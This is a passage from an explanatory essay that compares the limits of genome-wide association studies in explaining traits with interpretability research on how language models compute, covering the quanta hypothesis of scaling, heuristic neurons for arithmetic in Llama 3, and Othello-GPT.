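The psychologist Eric Turkheimer doubts that enough GWAS associations will eventually add up to a mechanism for human behaviour, even though they identify particular places in the genome. *Book Review*, an essay on his *Understanding the Nature-Nurture Debate*, lists the three laws of behavioural genetics that he proposed in 2000: all behavioural traits are heritable, growing up in the same family matters less than genes do, and a substantial part of the variation comes from neither.

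If every behavioural trait is heritable, we learn little about a particular one by finding that it is heritable. Divorce is heritable in twin studies, but hardly anyone expects biologists to discover a mechanism for it. Genes might affect it through temperament, health, religious belief, looks, income and much else. Turkheimer calls such a finding a weak genetic explanation, meaning that genetic differences are correlated with differences in the trait, by whatever route. For a strong explanation, biologists would have to identify a specific mechanism, as they have for cystic fibrosis.

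The "gloomy prospect" is that no explanation stronger than statistical association is available for most behaviour. Psychologists first used the phrase for the possibility that the most important environmental influences are accidents peculiar to one person. Turkheimer extended it to genes. Each gene's effect may be so small, and depend so much on other genes and on circumstances, that researchers could keep collecting associations forever without reaching a general account.

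Some philosophers divide the problem of missing heritability into three gaps. The numerical gap is the difference between heritability estimates from relatives and those from DNA, which for height are 88% and 71%. The prediction gap is the difference between the DNA-based estimate and what a polygenic score can predict, which is about 40% for height. The mechanism gap is the missing account of how the variants produce the trait. Larger samples should narrow the prediction gap but do much less for the mechanism gap, because each new association is another one that a mechanism would have to explain.

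Results in psychiatry give the pessimists some support. In *The Coherence Problem*, Reimers, Craver and colleagues (2019) observe that many recent genetic associations with behavioural traits and psychiatric disorders have replicated in independent data, but that researchers have identified few if any causal mechanisms from the genes.

### When a list of genes makes sense

Turkheimer's pessimism would be justified if the genes on the list had nothing to do with each other. Whether they do is partly an empirical question. In a 2018 talk, *The Coherence Problems of GWAS*, the philosopher Carl Craver argued that critics had conflated several problems under the name of coherence. *Gloomy Prospects and Roller Coasters* (2022), a reply to Turkheimer, separates two of them, heterogeneity and complexity, and argues that each threatens coherence independently.

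The difference matters because the two problems call for different remedies. The remedy for heterogeneity is to sort the patients better. If depression were really five diseases with the same symptoms, each involving 20 genes, a GWAS that treated them as one would produce a list of 100 genes that make no sense together, although each group of 20 might. The genes would also be harder to find, because a variant that affects only a fifth of the patients has about a fifth of the apparent effect, so the study needs about 25 times as many people to detect it.

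If depression were instead one disease with a single mechanism, involving 100 genes that interact in complicated ways, the list of genes would be coherent in principle. Sorting patients would not help, and researchers would need to know how the genes' products work together. *Explanation in Contexts of Causal Complexity* draws a similar distinction between having many causes and having different causes in different patients. It adds that both are especially troublesome in psychiatry but occur in many areas of medicine.

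*Gloomy Prospects and Roller Coasters* recommends databases of protein interactions and network analysis tools. One simple way to use them is to count the known interactions among the genes on a list. A list of 100 genes contains 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a thousand interacts across the genome, chance alone would give about five interactions on the list, so finding 30 would suggest that many of the genes take part in the same processes. The comparison has to account for biologists having recorded more interactions for the genes they have studied most. Dozmorov, Cresswell and colleagues (2020), in *A method for estimating coherence of molecular mechanisms in major human disease*, developed a way to estimate coherence for a range of diseases and traits. Even a highly coherent list only helps a biologist decide where to look for a mechanism, and doesn't show what the mechanism is or whether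 a drug should speed it up or slow it down.

### Causes without mechanisms

The psychologists James Madole and Paige Harden have a different answer to the pessimists. They accept that a GWAS within families reveals no mechanism, but argue that a randomized trial reveals none either. People took aspirin for pain for some 70 years before anyone could explain how it worked. A trial shows that a treatment makes a difference on average, though the effect may vary between patients and may depend on many other causes. Comparing siblings, who inherit their parents' alleles at random, shows the same about an allele. Madole and Harden call such causes shallow, but think they are still worth knowing.

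Critics reply that the comparison with a randomized trial is too favorable to genetics. Everyone in a trial's treatment group gets much the same treatment, but two pairs of siblings can have the same difference in polygenic score because of entirely different alleles. A higher score can therefore correspond to many different treatments, which makes it harder to turn the result into an intervention.

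The analogy works better for a single variant, since an extra copy of an allele is a highly uniform treatment. But because of linkage disequilibrium, even comparing siblings can't show which variant in a stretch of DNA is responsible. Shallow causal knowledge is clearly more than a correlation, and it is enough for some purposes, such as ruling out that an association merely reflects differences between families. It falls well short of what Turkheimer asked for, though, so the best evidence against him would be cases in which an association led to a mechanism.

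### From an association to a treatment: BCL11A

Sickle cell disease results from a mutation in the gene for one part of adult haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The altered haemoglobin sticks together, bends the cells out of shape and causes attacks of severe pain. Before birth, people make a different version, fetal haemoglobin, which the mutation does not affect. Most stop making it in infancy, but some adults still make a little. Doctors had long noticed that patients with more fetal haemoglobin tend to have milder disease, which gave geneticists a reason to study why its level varies.

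In 2007 and 2008, GWAS associated fetal haemoglobin levels with common variants in the gene BCL11A. Biologists had studied it mostly in white blood cells and lymphoma, so it would not have been an obvious candidate. The association could not show whether BCL11A itself was responsible, or whether the gene raised or lowered fetal haemoglobin.

To settle this, researchers reduced the amount of BCL11A protein in developing human red blood cells in the laboratory. The cells made more fetal haemoglobin, so BCL11A normally limits its production. Later experiments showed that the protein keeps the fetal haemoglobin genes switched off in adults, and that blocking BCL11A production in the red blood cells of mice with sickle cell disease largely corrected the disease.

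A drug that removed BCL11A everywhere would be dangerous because other cells need it. The exact position of the associated variants was useful because they lie in an enhancer, a piece of regulatory DNA that raises the gene's output in developing red blood cells but is not needed for its output in white blood cells. Damaging the enhancer therefore lowers BCL11A in developing red blood cells, where doctors want less of it, and leaves it working elsewhere.

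This is the basis of the treatment Casgevy. Doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the enhancer, and return the cells after chemotherapy has cleared space for them in the bone marrow. British and American regulators approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease in late 2023, about 16 years after the first association.

The GWAS contributed little beyond the location. All the later steps depended on being able to intervene in the right type of cell and measure the result. Fetal haemoglobin was also a much more favourable case than height or schizophrenia, because it is a relatively simple trait, the amount of one protein in one type of cell, and a few places in the genome account for a large share of its genetic variation.

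Other associations have helped researchers find at least part of the mechanism behind more complex diseases. Boyle and colleagues mention that leading GWAS results helped uncover the role of autophagy, the process by which cells break down and recycle their own parts, in Crohn's disease. In obesity, associated variants led researchers to two genes, IRX3 and IRX5, that help control how fat cells develop. The variants are inside a different gene, FTO, which at first seemed the obvious cause. In schizophrenia, researchers traced one association to the C4 genes, which affect how the developing brain prunes connections between neurons.

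These cases show that associations can lead to mechanisms. They are weaker evidence against Turkheimer's position, which concerns behaviour and psychiatric traits. C4 is the only example that involves such a trait, and it accounts for a small part of the risk of one disorder. The examples also don't show how often such attempts fail, because all of them are successes. Even so, finding the mechanism for one gene out of hundreds can be valuable if it suggests a treatment.

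### Weak variants and strong drugs

A gene can be a good drug target even if its variants barely affect the trait. The gene HMGCR encodes an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol, and statins block that enzyme. Common variants near HMGCR change LDL cholesterol by only a few per cent, whereas statins typically lower it by 30% or more.

The association measures the effect of the small change in the gene's activity that happened to spread through the population. A drug can change the activity far more. Suppose that an allele lowers the amount of an enzyme by 5% and LDL by 1%. If the response were proportional, a drug that blocked half of the enzyme would lower LDL by 10%. Because this effect is ten times as large, the drug would explain 100 times as much variance if it were as common as the allele. Lewontin's argument about the gene that never varies therefore also applies to a gene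 that varies only a little.

Wray and colleagues add that such a drug can help patients whether or not they carry the risk allele, because the allele points to a biological pathway that matters for the disease and exists in everyone. They also cite a GWAS of type 2 diabetes with 74,124 patients that found 243 significant signals, most of them in regulatory DNA. The study highlighted 18 genes as drug targets already validated in humans.

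HMGCR shows that a GWAS can pick out a good drug target even where the natural variants have weak effects, although statins were in use long before the first GWAS and so were not discovered through genetics. The direction of the association also indicates whether a drug should block or stimulate the enzyme. If the allele that lowers the enzyme's activity also lowers LDL, the drug should block it. None of this requires knowing how the gene's effect reaches the trait, although a drug company would want to know that before spending much money.

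### Switching off every gene in turn

The work on BCL11A took years for a single gene, and researchers can hardly repeat it for thousands. Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* reports the geneticist Mineto Ota's comparison of GWAS results to a map with a starting point and a destination but no roads between them. To find the roads on a large scale, his team used data from a method called Perturb-seq, which works as follows:

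1. Researchers take a large pool of cells and add a library of guide molecules, each of which directs a CRISPR tool to one gene. The version that Ota's team relied on does not cut the gene but sharply reduces its expression, which geneticists call knocking it down.
2. They leave the cells long enough for the effects to spread to other genes.
3. They sequence the RNA in each cell separately. This identifies the guide the cell received, and so the gene they knocked down, and it measures the expression of the cell's other genes at the same time.
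4. They average over the cells that received the same guide and compare them with unaltered cells.

The result is a large table in which each entry, *β*(*x*→*y*), is the change in gene *y*'s expression when researchers knock down gene *x*. It includes effects that pass through any number of other genes, so it measures the total influence of *x* on *y* without showing the path. Unlike a correlation between the expression of two genes, it has a known direction, because the researchers changed *x*.

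*Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025) combined such a table with human data. It is a preprint from a team that includes Jonathan Pritchard, one of the originators of the omnigenic model. The only genome-wide Perturb-seq data set published at the time came from K562, a leukaemia cell line that resembles the precursors of red blood cells. The experiment targeted 9,867 genes, with a median of 166 usable cells per gene. Of the 468 human traits the team checked, only those of the red blood cell lineage had heritability concentrated in the DNA that is open in K562. The team therefore chose three of these traits and focused on the average amount of haemoglobin per red blood cell (MCH).

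For the link to people, the team relied mainly on burden tests rather than GWAS. A burden test pools all the rare mutations that should destroy a gene's product, here those with a frequency below 0.01%, and estimates how much carriers differ from other people. With data from 454,787 people, such tests linked 90 genes to MCH, compared with 634 separate signals in a GWAS. The burden results are fewer but suit this purpose better. They identify the gene without guesswork about neighbouring variants, they show whether losing the gene raises or lowers the trait, and losing one working copy resembles a knockdown more closely than a weak common variant does. Because few people carry these mutations, the estimates are noisy, so the team made them more precise with a statistical model that uses information from similar genes.

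### What the combined data explained

The team began with HBA1, a haemoglobin gene whose loss greatly lowers MCH. If gene *x* normally raises the expression of HBA1, people who lack a working copy of *x* should have less haemoglobin per cell. Across 9,498 genes, the effect of knocking down a gene on HBA1 expression correlated with the effect of losing that gene on MCH. Among the ten genes with the largest effects on MCH, seven had a detectable effect on HBA1, all in the predicted direction. No other gene expressed in these cells gave a stronger correlation than HBA1.

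The omnigenic model predicts this result, with HBA1 as a core gene and its regulators as peripheral genes. The correlation is probably weak, though, since the reported *p*-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would correspond to only about 0.05 in an ordinary test on that many genes. Noise in the burden estimates must account for some of the weakness, but one core gene clearly could not be expected to explain most of the others.

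The next step might have been to reconstruct the complete regulatory network, but Ota and colleagues considered that extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current data. Instead they grouped genes with similar expression into 60 programs, such as making haemoglobin or copying DNA, and measured how each knockdown changed each program's activity. They then modelled a gene's effect on MCH as a sum over programs:

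effect of *x* ≈ *β*(*x*→1)*θ*₁ + *β*(*x*→2)*θ*₂ + …

Here *β*(*x*→1) is the effect of knocking down gene *x* on program 1, and *θ*₁ is the effect of that program's activity on MCH. For example, knocking down the gene SUPT5H reduces haemoglobin synthesis, which lowers MCH. It also increases autophagy and one phase of the cell cycle, both of which lower MCH. All three terms are negative, so the model predicts a large effect, and in people, losing a working copy of SUPT5H does have one of the largest effects on MCH of any gene. When a gene's effects through different programs oppose each other, they partly cancel. One group of cell-cycle regulators whose effects reinforce each other had about three times the effect on MCH of another group whose effects conflict.

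The final model for MCH gave the correct direction of effect for 43 of the 59 top genes it covered, compared with about 30 expected by chance. Accuracy was also well above chance when the team left out each gene in turn and predicted its direction of effect from the others.

Most genes that raise MCH reduce the variation in red blood cell size, because the same programs affect both traits in opposite directions. The model correctly predicted opposite effects for 14 of the 16 genes that strongly show this pattern. It could also explain two exceptions, CAD and CALR, which lower both traits. In the model, each gene acts on two programs, one that affects only MCH and one that affects only the variation in cell size. A biologist with only a GWAS would see that these genes were unusual but wouldn't know why.

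### What it left unexplained

Some of the programs had unexpected effects on MCH. Genes that increase the activity of the DNA-copying program raise MCH, but the genes that make up the program lower it. Ota and colleagues suggest that the regulators change how long a cell spends copying its DNA, whereas losing one of the program's own genes disrupts cell division, which leaves larger cells with more haemoglobin. The regulators of the autophagy program had a clear effect on MCH, but its member genes had none on average. The expression of those genes apparently changes with autophagy without causing it, possibly because some of them can replace each other. Even experimental data on gene expression can therefore point to genes that accompany a process but don't cause the change in the trait.

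The choice of cell also limits what the method can explain. The K562 data were almost useless for lymphocytes and eosinophils, two types of white blood cell, even though K562 cells are also blood cells. Surprisingly, the data did help with a few traits far removed from blood, including body-mass index and the level of IGF-1, a growth hormone signal, apparently because many types of cell share the genes that control cell division. For most traits, researchers will need Perturb-seq data from closely matched cells. Those data will be difficult to get for schizophrenia, because the relevant cells develop over years inside a brain, and for traits such as height, which depend on several tissues at once.

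Common variants, which carry most of the heritability, remain largely unexplained. Among the 200 strongest regulators of HBA1, the odds of a significant burden result were 6.3 times higher than among other genes, but the odds of a nearby GWAS hit were only 2.1 times higher. The model also predicts the direction of a gene's effect much better than it explains how that effect arises. SUPT5H takes part in copying genes into RNA, but the model does not show how this slows autophagy. Perturb-seq measures only RNA, so it can miss processes that depend on protein changes.

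More data of the same kind may not be enough. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* (Aguirre, Spence and colleagues, 2025) says that the structure of gene regulation remains hard to infer precisely, even with large-scale experiments. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* notes that the effect of changing two genes often differs from the sum of their separate effects, and that there are far too many combinations to test. The 9,867 genes in the K562 experiment form about 49 million pairs. Testing every pair at 166 cells each would take about eight billion cells, and testing combinations of three genes would take many more.

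## Evidence that networks compute with many small mechanisms

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) borrowed the terms "monogenic" and "polygenic" from genetics to describe a language model's predictions. They call a prediction monogenic if a single skill or piece of knowledge determines how well the model makes it, and polygenic if many do.

As networks grow, their average loss, a measure of how badly they predict tokens, falls smoothly and predictably. Yet particular abilities often appear quite suddenly once a network reaches a certain size. To reconcile these observations, Michaud and colleagues proposed that the smooth loss curve is an average over a great many small jumps.

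### The quanta hypothesis

They called the unit behind each jump a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. The hypothesis has three parts:

1. Many prediction problems break down into quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network therefore knows everything a smaller one does, plus some further quanta.
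3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law, so a few quanta are useful very often and a great many are useful rarely.

These assumptions are enough to derive the smooth curve. Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used, and suppose that each prediction depends on only one of them (in other words, that all predictions are monogenic). Quantum *k* is then the relevant one with probability

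*p*ₖ = *k*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup> / *ζ*

where *α* sets how quickly the frequencies fall and *ζ* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that the loss is *b* on predictions whose quantum the network lacks and *a* on the others. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta has an average loss of

*L*(*n*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network hasn't learned. It is close to the area under the curve *k*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup>/*ζ* from *n* to infinity, which is *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>/(*αζ*). Therefore

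*L*(*n*) − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) *n*<sup>−*α*</sup> / (*αζ*)

and the loss above its minimum is proportional to *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>.

Michaud and colleagues connect this to network size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The number of quanta is then proportional to the number of parameters *N*, and the loss falls as *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>. For training data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only after training on enough examples that use it. Rarer quanta need more data, so the loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, with an exponent of *α*/(*α* + 1).

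### A data set built from separate skills

To test whether this mechanism can work, they made up a task of 500 puzzles. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label that identifies the puzzle. For each puzzle, the network must output whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. It has to learn which three bits matter, and using only two of them doesn't help, because the third can still make the count odd or even. With *α* set to 0.4, the first puzzle comes up about 630 times as often as the hundredth.

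Small networks trained on this task behaved much as the hypothesis predicts. Average loss fell roughly as a power law as networks and training sets grew. Loss on any single puzzle stayed high up to a certain size and then dropped. The networks solved the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, although the order was less regular when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data.

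The experiment shows that a smooth curve can come from many sudden jumps. The researchers built the separate, all-or-nothing skills into the data, so the result is not evidence that language works this way.

### Most tokens look polygenic

Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors). Across the six smaller models, loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend. With this exponent, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by less than 6%, and halving the loss would take a model more than 4,000 times as large.

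They then plotted the loss on individual tokens against the size of the model. On some tokens the loss dropped once, at a particular size, as in the puzzles, but on most it dropped at several sizes. If larger models differ from smaller ones only in having more quanta, then several quanta, acquired at different sizes, must help the models predict each of those tokens. On this reading, most tokens are polygenic, to varying degrees.

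Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "monogenic" and "polygenic" presuppose their hypothesis that networks learn discrete skills, or quanta. They call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. Larger models may also compute in an entirely different way from smaller ones, rather than adding to their skills. A sudden drop in loss could be noise, since they trained only one model of each size. Where improvement is gradual, they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than highly polygenic tasks made of hidden quanta.

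Fisher also inferred many discrete factors from smooth variation, but he could rely on Mendel's experiments, which had already shown that inheritance is discrete. We have only scattered examples of discrete learning in language models. The best known is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Induction heads appear abruptly during training.

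Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so they grouped the tokens by that similarity. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. But the method puts each token in only one group, as though predicting it were a monogenic trait, and they thought this was probably unrealistic.

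If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law for use frequencies, with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the prediction but isn't a strict test of it, because doubling a model's size would lower its loss by about 15% if the exponent were −1.24, compared with 6% if it were −1.08. If the frequency law holds, a list of the most common quanta would leave many predictions unexplained.

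In a January 2026 reassessment, Michaud likened quanta to an organism's genes. Genes depend on each other, whereas the derivation treats quanta as independent. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that quanta might be better pictured as a hierarchy in which some depend on others.

### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

The quanta hypothesis doesn't specify what a quantum looks like inside a network. The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* suggests that learning a quantum means either learning a new heuristic or connecting two existing ones. Arithmetic is a convenient place to look for such heuristics, because researchers can easily generate thousands of problems and know the right answer to each.

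Nikankin and colleagues began their study of Llama3-8B by finding out which layers and attention heads matter. They applied activation patching to problems that the model answers correctly, and scored the effect of each replacement as

½ × [(*P*\*(*r*′) − *P*(*r*′)) / *P*(*r*′) + (*P*(*r*) − *P*\*(*r*)) / *P*\*(*r*)]

Here *r* is the correct answer, *r*′ is the answer to the problem that supplied the replacement, and *P* and *P*\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If the replacement raises the probability of *r*′ from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers that of *r* from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

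Just six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, though multiplication needs 20. Three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the "=" sign. From layer 16 onwards, a linear probe could read the correct answer at that position. The circuit has no attention heads in most of those later layers, so the researchers concluded that MLP neurons there write the answer.

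They then scored these neurons one at a time and kept only the highest-scoring ones, replacing the others with their average activations. About 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

The faithfulness measure is lenient because it depends on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the network would give the wrong answer. High faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee that the 3,200 neurons could solve nearly all the problems by themselves. The ablations described below are stronger evidence because they measure accuracy.

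### The rules that the neurons apply

To find out what each neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation on every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the resulting maps showed patterns that a person can recognize. They sorted these into five types:

| Type of rule | Example of when a neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
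| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The tens digit of a sum is 5 |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal, so subtracting them gives 0 |
| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to the result and directly raise the logits of numbers that fit it. Others respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem, and often don't raise the logits of any plausible answers. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons provide information for later neurons.

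An automated procedure then matched neurons to rules. If a rule applies to 9,000 pairs of numbers, the procedure selects the 9,000 pairs on which the neuron is most active (for neurons that raise the answer directly, the selection also depends on how much they raise it). The neuron counts as following the rule if the rule applies to at least 60% of those pairs. One neuron can match several rules.

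By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation follow at least one rule. The standard is easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow ones, because a neuron that responded at random would score about 50% on a rule that covers half of all pairs, such as "the first number is even". The other 9% of neurons, nearly 300 per operation, also ranked among the most important, but Nikankin and colleagues could not clearly identify a pattern in them. They say these neurons may follow rules that people don't recognize.

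### One sum through several heuristics

Take 32 + 222 = 254. Nikankin and colleagues describe four addition neurons in detail, and this sum meets conditions attached to three of them:

- A neuron in one of the last layers matches sums between 240 and 270, sums between 250 and 300, and sums with a tens digit of 5. The number whose logit it raises most is 254.
- A neuron in layer 17 matches numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 32 and 222 do.
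- A neuron in layer 16 matches first numbers up to 50. It hardly narrows down the answer, but later neurons could use it to estimate the size of the sum.

The fourth neuron, which matches sums with a tens digit of 6, shouldn't contribute to this one.

None of these rules gives the answer alone. The first neuron's range and tens-digit rules together narrow it to the ten numbers from 250 to 259. If both numbers being added have a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, their sum has a remainder of 4, so only 254 and 259 remain. The numbers being added are both even, so a rule about even numbers would rule out 259.

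However, the network adds logits rather than ruling answers out. Suppose that the three conditions (a number in the 250s, a remainder of 4 after division by 5, and an even number) each add 1 to the logit of every number that meets them, and that all logits start equal. Of the numbers from 0 to 1,000, only 254 meets all three, so it is the most likely answer. But 104 others meet two, and 254 has a probability below 1%. If each condition adds 10 instead, the probability of 254 rises above 99%. The network's output therefore depends on both which rules apply and how strongly the neurons promote the answer.

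The model's mistakes are consistent with this account. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of relevant heuristics can't explain the errors. But on those problems, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly smaller.

### What happens when researchers remove the heuristics

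In their first ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The neurons therefore matter most on the problems their rule applies to. Most answers stayed correct without a whole rule, partly because other rules still supported them and partly because the missing neurons hadn't responded to every problem their rule covered.

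In the second experiment, for each problem, they switched off neurons whose rules matched it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The model can often solve a problem with one relevant rule missing, but not with many missing at once.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also study how the heuristics develop. They found that the final set built up gradually, and they saw no sign that it had replaced an earlier method. If each heuristic is a small quantum, one would expect arithmetic to improve gradually. But the copies they compared were 10,000 training steps apart, too far to show whether individual neurons learned their rules suddenly.

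### The same sums in words and code

Nikankin and colleagues tested only bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the same neurons also do the arithmetic in word problems and Python code. They studied three Llama 3 models, including the 8B model from the earlier work, and ranked the important neurons separately for each format.

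The three rankings agreed best on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less on lower-ranked ones. When the researchers kept only the neurons that all three formats shared and replaced the other late-layer MLP neurons with averages, faithfulness for addition and subtraction was close to the whole model's. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so these results concern only the last stage of the computation.

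Llama3-8B correctly answered 97% of the multiplication problems when they were written in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. To find out why accuracy differed, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. They concluded that the model usually fails because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because it uses different neurons.

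The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both runs involved the same two numbers, and the copied neurons write the answer, so copying them from a successful run also copies the correct answer, whatever caused the original failure. The result is good evidence that these neurons carry the answer in all three formats, but it doesn't show where the failure occurred.

The abstract also states that the shared neurons consistently belong to the same families of heuristics in every format, but the detailed results are more mixed. In Llama3-8B, the share of neurons with exactly the same set of families in all three formats was 54% for addition, between 20% and 25% for the other operations, and 31% on average. Exact agreement is a strict test when one neuron can belong to several families. By a less strict measure, which compares two formats, an average of 75% of the families a neuron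 had in either format were present in both. The neurons seem to have similar roles across formats, though often not identical ones.

### A network that learned Othello

Researchers have also found a bag of heuristics outside arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues point to concurrent work on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal in the board game Othello. A player captures a line of the opponent's pieces by enclosing it between a new piece and one already on the board. The network never sees the board, yet linear probes can read the state of each square from its activations. This had raised hopes that the network computes the board with a compact algorithm.

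In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers found many local rules instead. One neuron implements the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved. It applies this rule only at that place on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong about who owns B4 or C4, and later layers correct the error.

Other neurons recognize patterns of pieces that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and individual neurons in three of the layers identified about 75% of them almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons usually made little difference. In most of the later layers, removal lowered the probability of the relevant move by about 1.5% on average. In the last layer, removal raised that probability by 15%, so the neurons there normally make the move less likely.

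The researchers' best guess was that the network doesn't also contain a compact algorithm, but they couldn't rule one out. The network may not be able to use the obvious algorithm, which is to replay the game and update the board after each move, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Othello-GPT is also very large for such a simple game, so it has room for thousands of special rules. Its top predicted move is illegal only about 0.01% of the time, so a bag of heuristics can be very accurate.

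### Evidence for cleaner algorithms in addition

Other researchers have described addition in language models much more compactly. Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models add using Fourier features, which represent a number by its position in repeating cycles. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that models represent numbers geometrically and add them using trigonometry.

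The basic idea is to treat a number as an angle. On a clock face with ten marks, each step is 36°, so 32 and 222 both point to the second mark, at 72°. The angles add up to 144°, the fourth mark, and the sum must therefore end in 4. A network can add the angles with the identity

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

On a clock with 100 marks, the same procedure gives the last two digits, 54. A rough estimate of the sum's size is then enough to get 254. This one short method works for every addition problem.

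Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku splits up addition in a similar way. According to Naganna and colleagues, work published in 2025 described two parallel pathways, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for fine detail. For 32 + 222, one pathway might place the sum in the 250s while the other computes the last digit, 4.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features help models add, but consider them only part of the mechanism. They note that Zhou's team studied models given extra training on arithmetic, while they used models without it. They also found many heuristics that don't involve cycles. Their account covers all four arithmetic operations, whereas adding the angles that represent two numbers doesn't offer an equally simple way to multiply or divide them.

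The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 is responding to a position on a clock with five marks. The addition neuron for a tens digit of 6 most strongly raises ten number tokens, including 164, 163, 464 and 363, that all end in 63 or 64, as expected if it reads a clock with 100 marks. Researchers would list many heuristics if they examined such neurons separately, but might find a single method if they examined the geometry of the whole layer.

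### Many rules or one parallel algorithm

A list of local rules can itself be an algorithm, because any method that runs in parallel looks like a collection of separate parts when examined closely. Children learn to add from right to left, carrying as they go, but a circuit that adds two binary numbers can work out all the carries at once. A position produces a carry if both its digits are 1, or if both digits are 1 at some position further right and at least one digit is 1 at every position after that, up to and including the given one. For ten-digit numbers, this requires 55 separate checks. A researcher who switched them off one by one would find that each matters for some sums and not for others, as with the arithmetic neurons, even though a one-sentence rule generates all 55.

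It would therefore help to know whether a short description generates the heuristics in Llama3-8B. Trigonometry might generate the remainder and digit rules for addition, but it is harder to see what would also generate the ranges, the special treatment of identical numbers and the unusual sets of results in division.

Errors are some evidence that a network uses many small mechanisms, since an exact algorithm would make none. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but 84% of multiplications. However, a network can also make errors by carrying out a good algorithm imprecisely. For example, if it represents numbers as angles on a clock with 100 marks, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small inaccuracy in the angle would put the answer off by one.

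Llama 3 may have another reason to use heuristics: it receives each of these numbers as a single token, without the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently. The Llama 3 models are also small and old by current standards, and today's largest models may do arithmetic in other ways.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defends the strongest version of the claim, that heuristics and their combinations are a useful model of everything a network computes. According to the essay, the claim's main weakness is that some versions are impossible to refute, because one can break down almost any computation into heuristics by using enough of them. It is easier, the essay argues, to test whether people can understand the resulting rules.

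It adds that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers will tend to report more of them however networks work. This bias affects the arithmetic results too. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rule types from patterns they could recognize by eye, so a neuron that is part of a more complicated mechanism could be among the unclassified 9%, or could match a simple rule well enough to pass the 60% threshold.

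## What corresponds to what: variant, population, trait and core gene in a network

Alexander (2018), in *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, applies the omnigenic model to psychiatry. He suggests that psychiatrists should stop looking for "the cause" of depression and expect a very large number of small causes. He imagines a "polycausal score" that predicts depression from a hundred measurements, including blood zinc and parental love, but thinks it would probably fail in practice. One difficulty is that psychological causes influence each other in many ways, whereas DNA comes in discrete units that a person's life doesn't alter.

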